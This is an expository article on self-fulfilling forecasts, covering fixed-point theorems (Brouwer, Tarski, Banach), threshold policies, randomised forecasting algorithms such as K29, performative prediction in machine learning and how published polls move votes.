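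An increasing map can jump only upwards. Such a jump can carry the graph from below the diagonal to above it without a fixed point there, but the map must still have a fixed point somewhere. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump can't take it from above to below without meeting the diagonal. Suppose depositors stay calm if the announced probability of a run is below 50% and panic otherwise, so that the real probability is 10% for announcements below 50% and 90% for the rest. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both accurate. With the central bank's loans, the real probability is instead 90% for announcements below 50% and 10% for the rest, so no forecast is accurate.

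For forecasts between 0 and 1, Tarski also proved a result that covers both continuous and increasing maps. He credits A. P. Morse with noticing in 1949 that an earlier version could be improved in this way. The map may rise and fall, but any jumps must be upwards. At a jump, its value must be no lower than the values it approaches from the left and no higher than those it approaches from the right. An accurate forecast therefore exists even when the response is contrarian, provided the response is gradual.

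Completeness plays a similar role here to compactness in Brouwer's theorem. The petrol-shortage map is increasing, but it has no fixed point once the forecaster rules out zero, because the remaining forecasts don't include their greatest lower bound. Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, proved that a lattice must be complete if every increasing map on it has a fixed point, so the condition can't be weakened.

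Tarski's theorem, unlike Brouwer's, works for whole numbers, which partly answers Aubert's objection that Simon had treated votes as continuous. With a bandwagon effect, publishing a higher vote total never reduces the actual total, so at least one whole-number prediction is exactly right, however abruptly voters react. With an underdog effect, publishing a higher total reduces the actual total, so Tarski's theorem doesn't apply and Aubert's objection stands, though the prediction error may be tiny in a large electorate.

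Tarski's theorem also applies to forecasts for many banks at once. If a higher forecast for one bank never makes a run on any bank less likely, then one self-consistent set of forecasts gives every bank its lowest self-consistent probability of a run, and another gives every bank its highest. The theorem is less useful for a race between candidates, because raising one candidate's probability lowers another's, so no forecast is at least as high as a different forecast for every candidate.

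Brouwer's theorem assumes continuity and shows only that a fixed point exists. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that assuming monotonicity instead yields a canonical fixed point. He uses this for forecasts that are sets of probabilities. For a single probability, which fixed point is least depends on how the question is worded, because the lowest accurate probability of a run corresponds to the highest accurate probability of no run.

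### Number, location, stability and cost

None of these theorems limits the number of accurate forecasts. If people made every announced probability come true, so that f(p) = p for every p, every forecast would be accurate. For a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself, the number of accurate forecasts is odd if the graph starts above the diagonal, ends below it and crosses it wherever they meet, so a forecaster who has found two should expect a third.

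The theorems also give little help in locating an accurate forecast. The response maps f(p) = 0.99p and f(p) = 0.99p + 0.01 differ by only one percentage point everywhere, yet the only accurate forecast is 0% for the first and 100% for the second. A forecaster who knew the response to within a point might therefore have no idea where the accurate forecast was. That would do little harm here, since every announcement is within a point of the result, but it shows that a forecast with a small error can be far from any exactly accurate one. The proof through Sperner's lemma finds forecasts with small errors, but for a given size of room it doesn't ensure that an exactly accurate forecast is nearby.

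The existence of a fixed point also does not imply that it is stable. If a newspaper in the three-way race published 70%, 20% and 10% and then kept replacing each forecast with its result, it would return to its first forecast after three revisions and never get closer to the fixed point of one third each.

How long the search takes depends heavily on the number of outcomes. For a single probability, ten halvings reduce the interval to less than a thousandth of its original length. For three candidates, dividing the triangle into rooms with sides of 0.005 produces about 80,000 rooms, and the walk may pass through a great many of them. Roughgarden reports that with three or more outcomes the general problem is as hard as any in PPAD, a class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Both searches also require the value of f at each forecast tried, which a newspaper can't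 look up without a model of its readers.

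## When no forecast can be accurate

The simplest response map without an accurate forecast has only two values. Suppose an event happens if the announced probability p is below 0.5 and doesn't happen otherwise, so f(p) is 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 for every other p. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 50 percentage points, because the event is then certain. A forecast of 0.5 is too high by exactly 50 points, because the event is then impossible, and higher forecasts are off by more. The smallest possible error is therefore 50 percentage points.

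*Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* (Vovk, 2006) credits this example to the statistician Philip Dawid. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) traces the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

Anyone who knows the rule and hears the forecast can privately predict the event and make money from it. Vovk and Shafer describe a gambler who bets at the forecaster's odds and doubles their money every time. If the forecast is 40%, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents. A gambler with $60 buys 100 tickets for $40, the event happens, and the gambler now has $120. When the forecast is 50% or more, the gambler bets against the event in the same way. After ten bets, the gambler has more than $61,000.

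### Jumps and steep slopes

This failure is caused by the jump in the audience's response, not by its contrarian response alone. Suppose f(p) is 1 up to p = 0.49 and 0 from p = 0.51 onwards, and falls in a straight line between them. This audience is almost exactly as contrarian as the original one, yet a forecast of 0.5 is accurate. The 1954 proofs showed that a continuous f always has some p where f(p) = p. The original f has none because its jump skips the value that would have matched the forecast.

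A forecaster may still struggle to use the accurate forecast when the slope is steep. The line between 0.49 and 0.51 has a slope of −50, so announcing 0.501 instead of 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.45. If the slope is −s, a forecast that misses the accurate figure by e differs from the resulting probability by (1 + s)e.

### Policies with a threshold

Institutions create jumps when they act only once a forecast passes a fixed level. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. A forecaster announces the probability of a large number of new cases. If it is above 50%, policymakers impose social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. Announcing 80% therefore prevents the outbreak and announcing 20% allows it, so both forecasts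 are inaccurate, as is any other figure.

This can happen even when the policy is not certain to succeed. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) discusses the early warning systems that American school districts use to estimate each student's chance of graduating and help those at risk. Perdomo notes that counsellors often give extra attention to students whose estimate is below a fixed threshold. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and the school helps everyone with an estimate below 60%. Any estimate below 60% then raises the student's chance to 80%, while any other estimate leaves it at 40%. The most accurate estimate possible is 60%, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

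If the school's system gives this student a 40% chance of graduating, the student gets help and probably graduates, so the estimate looks like a mistake. But 40% was the correct chance without help, and the estimate was useful because it led to that help. Kim and Perdomo describe this as a conflict between forecasting outcomes and steering people towards better ones.

For cases like these, Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which state the expected outcome under each policy. The Covid-19 forecaster would announce that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Policymakers then choose distancing, and there are few cases. Both parts of the forecast are correct, although events test only the part about the chosen policy.

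Conditional forecasts can fail if the announcement affects the outcome other than through the policy. If people read that there will be many cases without distancing and decide to stay at home, there may be few cases even though the government does nothing. Suppose we know only which things affect which. Boeken and colleagues prove that we can then be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if, once we know the policy, knowing the forecast would not help us predict the outcome. They also mention epidemiologists who avoid the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead, before any new policy could have much effect.

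### Arthur's bar problem

A crowd can produce a jump even when no authority sets a threshold. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays home if they expect more. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many came in past weeks. If they all believe a forecast of 40, all 100 go, and if they all believe a forecast of 80, nobody does. Arthur concluded that no forecasting model could be correct if everyone used it.

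He then simulated people who each had several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as repeating last week's figure or averaging the last four weeks. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60.

Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, replies that a correct forecast exists if people randomise. He agrees that no single attendance figure can be correct if everyone believes it. But if each person goes with a probability of about 60%, and everyone knows this, attendance will be within five of 60 in roughly three weeks out of four. The bar is about as likely to be too crowded as not, so nobody has a reason to prefer going to staying at home, or the reverse. The forecast is a probability distribution over attendance, and it remains correct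 when everyone believes it.

Arthur had mentioned this solution but objected that it doesn't explain how people who reason in ordinary ways would arrive at it. Zambrano answers that the simulated people behave as if they were following a known learning rule from game theory, in which players respond to a record of past behaviour that gives more weight to recent weeks. He argues that this rule leads to attendance like that of people who randomise.

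His own figures support this only partly. In a run of 10,000 weeks, the median attendance was exactly 60 and the mean was 59.07, as the theory predicts. But the standard deviation was 12.8, and it would be about 4.9 if 100 people each decided independently to go with a probability of 60%. Attendance also crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 for a random sequence, so a quiet week usually followed a crowded one. Someone who noticed this could have chosen better evenings than the simulated people did.

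Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, adds a case with an accurate forecast that nobody would like. If people would rather stay at home than sit in an empty bar, a forecast of zero attendance is accurate, because everyone who believes it stays away. He also shows that a forecast of the attendance at which people are indifferent between going and staying home can be right to within one person, but only if the right number of them go. They have no more reason to go than the indifferent drivers in the traffic example have to pick a particular route.

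### Smoother responses and small errors

In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets infers from the bar problem that attendance can settle down only if people differ in lasting ways. Such differences can also remove the jump, as they did for drivers with different switching points. For example, if the largest crowds that the 100 people would tolerate were spread evenly between 40 and 80, 57 or 58 people would come after a forecast of 57.

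Uncertainty about a single decision-maker has the same effect. Suppose the probability that policymakers impose distancing rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at a forecast of 55%. The probability of many cases then falls from 1 to 0 over the same range, so a forecast of 50% is accurate. The forecaster still has to be precise, because a forecast of 51% would lower the probability of many cases to 40% and so be wrong by 11 points.

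Forecasters usually can't make their audience respond less abruptly, but policymakers can choose a gradual response. The central bank described earlier could lend in proportion to p, the announced probability of a run, instead of waiting until p reaches 50%. If that made the real probability 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 50% would be accurate. But half of the banks given that forecast would then suffer runs, compared with only one in ten under the old policy. It would be foolish to give up such an effective policy just to make the forecast accurate.

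Another option is to accept a small error. In Perdomo's example, the outcome is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. No forecast is exactly right, but few people would mind an error of one point. In general, where the graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it, some forecast at or just beside the jump is off by about half the jump's height or less. That limit is one point in Perdomo's example, but 20 points for the school and 50 for the event at the start of this section. Accepting an error is reasonable only if crossing the threshold makes little difference to the outcome.

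### Announcing 49% or 51% at random

A forecaster can also randomise, which works even if the jump is large and the audience does not change. Suppose an event happens only if the announced probability is below 0.5, and the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. The event happens after every announcement of 0.49 and never after 0.51. Over many events, the forecasts average 0.5 and half of the events happen, so forecasts and outcomes agree on average. The 1954 papers required only this agreement, and no single fixed forecast could have achieved it.

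We can also apply stricter tests. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that the error is y − p. A test gives each forecast a weight c(p), multiplies the error by this weight, and averages the result over many events. The closer this average is to zero, the better the forecaster has done on the test. With the coin toss, the errors are +0.51 and −0.51 equally often, so the average is

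½ × 0.51 × (c(0.49) − c(0.51)) = 0.255 × (c(0.49) − c(0.51)).

If the weight changes by at most 0.02 between 0.49 and 0.51, the test detects an error of at most 0.0051. One such test uses the forecast itself as the weight. If the forecaster chooses between 0.499 and 0.501 instead, that test detects an error of about 0.0005. Moving the two numbers closer together can make the detected error as small as desired on any test whose weight varies continuously with the forecast.

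A test that gives forecasts of 0.49 a weight of 1 and forecasts of 0.51 a weight of 0 detects an error of 0.255, because every event forecast at 0.49 happens. The forecaster is therefore not calibrated in the strict sense, which requires 49% of those events to happen. Rounding all the forecasts to the nearest ten percent would hide the error, because half of the events with a forecast of about 50% happen.

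### Forecasting well against any response

The idea of randomising comes from work on forecasters who face an opponent. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) consider a game in which the opponent picks the data and the forecaster picks a forecasting method. Any method that doesn't randomise does badly on some data, but a forecaster who can randomise can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the data.

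Vovk and Shafer extended this result from calibration to any given collection of statistical tests, including tests whose weights jump. But in their version, the forecaster conceals each forecast until after the outcome. That would make the forecast a private prediction, so the result doesn't help a forecaster whose audience reacts to the announced number.

Vovk calls randomisation and continuity two "cheats" that get around Dawid's example. Continuity means using only tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast. A forecaster can pass such tests even if the audience hears each forecast before reacting. One algorithm that does this is K29, which Vovk derives from a 1929 proof by Andrei Kolmogorov.

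K29 is easiest to follow with two tests. The first weights all past errors equally and adds them to get A. The second multiplies each error by its forecast before adding, which gives B. The forecaster announces the p between 0 and 1 for which A + pB = 0. If no such p exists, the forecaster announces 1 when A + pB is positive throughout the range and 0 when it is negative. Any forecast will do in the first round. The table applies K29 to the event that happens only if p is below 0.5, starting with a forecast of 1.

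| Round | A | B | Forecast | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | −2 | 0.50 | No |
| 7 | 0.50 | −2.25 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.28 | −2.08 | 0.62 | No |
| 9 | 0.66 | −2.46 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.39 | −2.26 | 0.62 | No |

The forecasts keep alternating above and below 0.5 and gradually get closer to it. After 10,000 rounds they are about 0.493 and 0.505, and the average error over all rounds is about 0.0025. The method produces roughly the same mixture as the coin toss, even though the forecaster never knew the response map.

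We can prove that this works for any response. If the new error is e, then A increases by e and B by pe, so A² + B² increases by

2e(A + pB) + (1 + p²)e².

The first term is zero if A + pB = 0. If A + pB is positive for every p from 0 to 1, the forecast is 1, so e can't be positive and the first term is at most zero. If A + pB is always negative, the forecast is 0, so e can't be negative and the first term is again at most zero. The second term is never more than 2. After n rounds, A² + B² is therefore at most about 2n, and the average error on either test is at most √(2/n), which is about 0.014 for 10,000 rounds. The proof doesn't assume anything about how the audience chooses the outcome, so the audience may even choose it after hearing p.

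### Perdomo's theorem

Perdomo turns algorithms of this kind into a forecaster for events that respond to forecasts. His theorem covers forecasts about many separate cases with known features x, such as students with known past grades. The forecaster first runs the algorithm for n rounds, each time announcing a forecast for one case and observing the outcome. In each round, the algorithm has a rule for turning features into a forecast, and the forecaster saves all n rules. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of the saved rules at random and announces the forecast it gives.

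Perdomo proves that this randomised predictor is accurate on every test in a chosen collection, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The tests can use the features as well as the forecast, so a school district could check its forecasts separately for each school. When the forecaster uses K29, the weights must vary continuously with the forecast. The outcomes must stay within fixed limits, but the response to a forecast can jump anywhere and by any amount within those limits. Earlier methods for finding performatively stable models required a sufficiently smooth response, which ruled out schools that use a threshold.

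The guaranteed maximum error becomes small only after many cases. For K29 with two tests whose weights lie between −1 and 1, Perdomo's formula gives a maximum error of about 0.09 after 10,000 cases and 0.009 after a million, with 95% confidence. With 100 tests, the maximum is about 0.02 after a million cases. These are worst-case limits, and the error in the table's example was far smaller. No method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general, because even the error in estimating a fixed probability from a sample shrinks at that rate.

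The theorem also assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome of the case it is about, not which cases come up or what their features are. Kim and Perdomo call this outcome performativity. It is plausible for a student whose counsellor reads the estimate, but less so for banks, because a forecast for one bank may frighten depositors at another. The theorem is also of little use for a national election, which a forecaster can't repeat thousands of times with the same response map.

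### What a randomised forecast gives up

A self-consistent forecast gives readers the real probability of the event once they have heard the forecast, so they can use the number to make decisions. The coin-tossing forecaster's readers can't do this, because the event is certain when they hear 49% and impossible when they hear 51%. The coin toss improves only the averages, and each announcement is as wrong as it would be without the toss.

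Vovk shows that a forecaster can stop a gambler from ever making a profit if the gambler must announce in advance how much they will bet at each possible forecast, and that amount varies continuously with the forecast. The gambler who doubled their money against a fixed forecast can still do so, because they switch abruptly from betting on the event to betting against it at exactly 0.5. Restricting the tests to continuous weights excludes such gamblers.

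Choosing forecasts at random also fails some of the people who most need them. In the Covid-19 example, policymakers do nothing at 49% and impose distancing at 51%. A forecaster who picks between these figures at random will be right on average about how often there are many cases. But whenever policymakers hear 49%, they do nothing and many cases are certain to follow, even though the forecast put the chance at 49%.

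A forecaster may also pass the tests while knowing very little. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One announces a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while the other always announces 50%. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The second would fail tests that used the previous day's weather, so the value of Perdomo's guarantee depends heavily on which tests the forecaster chooses.

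## Why weak influence leaves only one accurate forecast

When the response map f is continuous, at least one forecast is accurate. There is only one if, across the whole range, raising the forecast by a point raises the outcome by less than a point. The gap f(p) − p then falls from p = 0 to p = 1, so it can cross zero only once. The gap's slope is the slope of f minus 1, so it is negative wherever f has a slope below 1.

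Several forecasts can therefore be accurate only if the graph is at least as steep as the diagonal somewhere. In the bank-run example, 10% and 60% are both accurate, so raising the forecast from 10% to 60% must raise the probability of a run by the same 50 points. Unless every forecast in between is also accurate, the graph must be steeper than the diagonal somewhere. It is steeper between forecasts of 30% and about 77%, where raising the forecast by one point raises the probability of a run by at most about 1.25 points.

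A contrarian response, however strong, never produces a second accurate forecast, because its graph has a negative slope. A downward jump can't add one either, although it can remove the only one. An upward jump counts as a steep stretch, which is why there are two accurate forecasts for the depositors who panic at 50%.

This reasoning applies only to forecasts of a single number. Suppose two supermarket chains are considering a town that can support only one shop. Each opens only if the forecast gives the other less than a 50% chance of opening. Both responses are contrarian, but a forecast that only the first chain will open is accurate, and so is a forecast that only the second will.

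### Banach's theorem

For forecasts of several quantities, the Lipschitz constant takes the place of the slope. A response map has Lipschitz constant L if moving the forecast by any distance d moves the outcome by at most L × d. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a map with L below 1 has exactly one fixed point. The set of possible forecasts must include its limit points, but unlike in Brouwer's theorem, it needn't be bounded or convex. For example, if a painting always sold for $1,000 plus half the auction house's estimate, $2,000 would be the only accurate estimate, even if bidders had unlimited money and the price had no upper bound.

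Two accurate forecasts a distance d apart would lead to outcomes d apart, but the outcomes can be at most L × d apart, which is less than d, so there can't be two. An accurate forecast can be found by starting anywhere and repeatedly replacing the forecast with the outcome it produces. Each move is at most L times as long as the one before. If the first move has length e, all the moves together cover at most e + Le + L²e + …, which adds up to e/(1 − L). Because this total is finite, the forecasts converge to a point, and that point is accurate because outcomes vary continuously with forecasts.

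Two bounds come with the theorem. Let p* be the accurate forecast.

- |f(p) − p*| ≤ L|p − p*|. Each revision multiplies the distance to the accurate forecast by L or less.
- |p − p*| ≤ |f(p) − p|/(1 − L). A forecast that differs from its own outcome by e is within e/(1 − L) of the accurate one.

The second bound is useful because it depends on how far a forecast missed the outcome, which a forecaster can estimate without knowing p*. After a miss of 2 points, the accurate forecast is within 4 points of the original one if L is 0.5 and within 20 points if L is 0.9. If L is 0.99, as in the earlier maps 0.99p and 0.99p + 0.01, the bound is 200 points, which rules nothing out because probabilities span only 100 points.

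At L = 1 the theorem no longer applies. The earlier three-candidate race has L = 1 and one accurate forecast, which repeated revision never approaches. The map f(p) = p also has L = 1, but every forecast is accurate. L doesn't depend on the sign of the slope, so a steep contrarian response to a single-number forecast fails Banach's condition even though it allows only one accurate forecast.

### A poll with a small effect

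Take the earlier election example with a smaller lead, so that 52% of voters intend to support the candidate and publishing a figure of P% changes the vote to 52 + k(P − 50). The slope k is positive for a bandwagon effect and negative for an underdog effect, and the accurate figure is

P = 50 + 2/(1 − k).

| k | Accurate published figure | Change in that figure if the intended vote is 1 point higher |
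|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 51.33% | 0.67 points |
| −0.1 | 51.82% | 0.91 points |
| 0 | 52% | 1 point |
| 0.1 | 52.22% | 1.11 points |
| 0.5 | 54% | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 60% | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 70% | 10 points |

If k is 0.1 and the pollster simply prints 52%, the vote is 52.2%. The forecast misses by 0.2 points, so by the second bound the accurate figure is at most 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, points from 52%. Here it is exactly that far away. If k is −0.1, the vote is 51.8% and the bound is the same, but the accurate figure is only 0.18 points away.

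Effects this weak are hardly worth correcting for, because a survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, several times larger than the correction. If k were 0.9, a survey error of that size would move the calculated figure by 16 points, and the pollster would also need a very precise estimate of k.

A vote share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so suppose the line flattens at those limits. As k rises, the accurate figure reaches 100% at k = 0.96 and stays there. When k passes 1.04, two more accurate figures appear. At k = 1.2, for example, the pollster could correctly publish 0%, 40% or 100%. When k is between 1 and 1.04, there is still only one accurate figure, so a slope below 1 guarantees a single accurate forecast but isn't always necessary for it.

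### Retraining a model on data it has changed

In machine learning, deploying a model corresponds to making an announcement. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the theory of such models in *Performative Prediction*, which shares its title with the later survey. They measure errors with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known. A model is performatively stable if, on the data produced by deploying it, no other available model would have a lower average loss.

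Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting the best model to those data, and deploying that model in its place. A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point of this process, meaning that retraining gives the same model back. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a performatively stable forecast is the same thing as a self-consistent one if the forecaster's reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only reporting the true probability gets the best expected score.

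Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if Lβ/α is below 1. The three quantities describe successive steps in the feedback:

- L is the sensitivity of the data. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most L, measured by how far data points have to travel on average to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- β limits how much a change in a data point can alter its pull on the parameters. Data that move by L change the pull by at most Lβ.
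- α is the minimum curvature of the loss function. The more sharply the loss rises away from the best fit, the less a given change in the pull moves that fit.

Moving the parameters by one unit therefore moves the next best fit by at most Lβ/α. If Lβ/α is below 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem exactly one set of parameters is the best fit to the data it produces. When the model is a single number and the loss is half the squared error, α and β are both 1, so the condition is L < 1.

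Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, point out that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − Lβ/α) as the ratio Lβ/α approaches 1. Reducing the distance to the stable model to a hundredth of its initial value takes at most 7 rounds if the ratio is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9, and 459 if it is 0.99. They also prove that finding a stable model can become computationally hard when the ratio is just above 1.

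Even if a model only weakly influences the data, retraining may never settle when a small change in the data can greatly change the best fit. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y is a small positive multiple of θ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. If θ is positive, y is slightly positive and the best fit is −1. Using that model makes y slightly negative, so the best fit becomes 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. The only stable model is θ = 0. Because the loss has no curvature in θ, an arbitrarily small change in the data can move the best fit from one extreme to the other.

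They also simulated a lender, using 18,357 real credit records and an assumed rule for how applicants respond to its predictions. Applicants could adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged in a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, including at some strengths too high for the theorem to cover, but failed to converge when they responded strongly.

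A developer can increase α by adding a penalty for large parameters, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Suppose the pollster with k = 1.2 fits the published lead over 50% by squared error, with a penalty that shrinks each fitted lead to two thirds of the observed one. With this penalty, retraining settles on a unique stable forecast of 56.7%, but the vote is 60%.

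Even when only one forecast is accurate, it may not earn the best score. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.5) when the forecast is p. The only accurate forecast is about 76.7%, but announcing 90% gives the lowest expected squared error. The real probability is then 80%, so the forecast is off by 10 points. But the event is also more predictable, and the expected squared error is 0.17 instead of about 0.18. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response maps with L below 1 where the accurate forecast doesn't score best. Retraining avoids this problem because each round treats the current data as fixed.

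### Steep stretches, cutoffs and growing audiences

The slope has to stay below 1 over the whole range, not just near the forecasts the forecaster has tried. If the newspaper has printed only figures between 5% and 20% for its banks, it will have seen slopes of at most about 0.75. It could correctly infer that 10% is the only accurate forecast in that range, but it would be wrong to rule out 60% and 90%.

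In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual restrictions on influence "patently false in practice", mainly because doctors and schools often act at a cutoff, and no finite L bounds the resulting jump. They show that an institution can still achieve a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among several models. If Lβ/α is at most 1, averaging the models in a suitable mixture gives a single model that is also approximately stable, even when the ratio is exactly 1 and ordinary retraining can fail.

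A cutoff doesn't always cause a jump. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff. Moving the cutoff slightly affects only the applicants between the old and new values. L is then at most the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment times the highest density of applicants at any score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a loan changes the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points, L is 0.2 when applicants are spread evenly, but it could be as high as 1.2 if they were six times as dense near the cutoff.

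Forecasters usually have to estimate the response from data, which becomes harder as L approaches 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro study prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. To keep the shortfall from that frequency equally small at the stable model, a forecaster needs about 4 times as much data when L is 0.5 as when the model has no influence, and about 100 times as much when L is 0.9. The factor is 1/(1 − L)² because the feedback can magnify an error by 1/(1 − L), while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data.

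When L is 1 or more, they prove that no finite amount of data can guarantee informative prediction sets for every possible response. Their proof compares two audiences. One makes the event slightly more likely than forecast, up to a ceiling just below 100%, and the other makes it slightly less likely, down to a floor just above 0%. If the difference is one percentage point, the accurate forecasts are 99% and 1%, respectively, but a forecaster announcing 50% would need roughly 2,500 observations to tell the audiences apart. For any fixed amount of data, a small enough difference makes the audiences too hard to distinguish.

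Influence can also grow after a forecaster has measured it. If a fifth of voters see a poll and respond to it with k = 0.5, the whole electorate responds with k = 0.1. If everyone starts seeing the poll, k rises to 0.5. For the bank, suppose only some depositors read the newspaper, so the probability of a run moves a fraction w of the way from the 20% baseline to f(p).

| Fraction w | Accurate forecasts |
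|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% |
| 95% | 10.8% |
| 97% | 10.5%, 67.6% and 81.9% |
| 100% | 10%, 60% and 90% |

When w reaches about 96%, a second and third accurate forecast appear together near 75%. A newspaper that had been printing about 11% would see almost no change in its results, because the probability of a run after that announcement would barely move.

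## How much published polls move votes

The election examples so far used invented slopes. The slope is the number of points the vote would move if a pollster published a figure one point higher and voters' original intentions stayed the same. Few studies of polls measure exactly this. Most compare people who saw a poll with people who didn't, or candidates in first place with candidates in second, so turning their results into slopes requires extra assumptions.

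### Ways in which a poll can change the result

Besides the bandwagon and underdog effects, polls can lead to strategic voting. If a poll shows some voters that their favourite can't win, they switch to the acceptable candidate with the best chance, who may be the leader or the leader's strongest challenger. In a two-candidate race, nobody has a strategic reason to switch.

Polls can also change who votes. Supporters of a candidate with a large lead may decide that nobody needs their votes, and supporters of the other candidate may give up. The vote shares change only if one side loses a larger proportion of its voters than the other. Suppose that without a poll, turnout would be 65% and the leader would get 52% of the vote, and that a poll reduces turnout to 54%. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the leader still gets 52%. The leader gets 42% and loses if all the missing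 voters were the leader's supporters, and gets 63% if they were all the opponent's.

Polls may also produce a bandwagon effect among voters who have no wish to be on the winning side, if those voters treat a poll as evidence about how good the candidates are. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) models an electorate in which some people know how able each candidate is and the rest don't. All candidates claim to be able, so uninformed voters ignore these claims and look at the polls, which partly reflect what informed voters know. But a candidate may also be ahead because public opinion has moved towards their policies. Uninformed voters can't separate the two causes, so they attribute some of the lead to ability, and the candidate wins by more than they would have without polls.

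In Cukierman's model, a poll changes uninformed voters' minds to the extent that it surprises them. A published figure of 54% could therefore move many votes in one election and hardly any in another, so an estimate of a poll's effect in one election may not apply to the next.

### Why correlations don't measure the response

Polls and results would agree closely even if no voter saw a poll, because both depend on what voters want. Suppose a candidate has the support of 45% of voters in one district, 50% in another and 55% in a third. Pollsters report these figures exactly, and nobody reads them. A graph of votes against polls is then a straight line with a slope of 1, but the response map in every district is flat. Comparing changes in polls and votes over time has the same weakness, since a good debate performance can raise a candidate's poll figure one week and their vote the next.

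Asking voters about their expectations doesn't solve the problem. People who expect a candidate to win are more likely to say they will vote for that candidate, but Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, point out that the preference may be causing the expectation. They add that surveys after an election often overstate the winner's share of the vote. Some people may give the answer that sounds best, and the winner's supporters may be more willing to take part.

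To separate a poll's effect on votes from the opinions it measures, researchers need the published information to change for a reason unrelated to the candidate's support. They can change it themselves in an experiment, or look for an election in which a rule or an accident changed it.

### Experiments with polls

Fleitas (1971), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections*, ran an experiment simulating the kind of local contest in which voters know little about the issues or parties. Participants didn't switch votes when they saw only poll results, but some did when he added material meant to arouse their feelings about the candidates.

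Several later experiments found a bandwagon effect from polls alone. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* describes a survey experiment in which voters became more likely to choose a party when they learned it was gaining in the polls. There was weaker evidence that they abandoned parties losing ground, and no sign of an underdog effect. Dahlgaard, in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior*, found no evidence that the effect differed between social groups, and concluded that it comes from basic features of how people think about politics.

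*Everybody Follows the Crowd* gives some support to Cukierman's explanation. Participants in its experiment who believed that most voters favoured a candidate also judged that candidate more competent, and this judgement influenced their own preference. Past election results had a similar effect to polls.

In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average when participants saw polls. We can estimate a rough slope if we assume that there were two options, that the poll gave the leader 60%, and that a poll showing a tie would have changed no votes. If the 7% means percentage points, the slope is 7/10, or 0.7. If it means 7% of an original 60%, which is 4.2 points, the slope is 0.42. But if the poll gave the leader 55% and the gain was 7 points, the slope is 1.4, so we can't tell from this result whether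 the slope is below 1.

An experiment that shows different figures to different people avoids this difficulty. In *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra randomly assigned members of a national sample to see different levels of public support for three policies. The reported support affected people's attitudes, but the size of the effect depended on the issue, so one slope may not be enough even for a single country.

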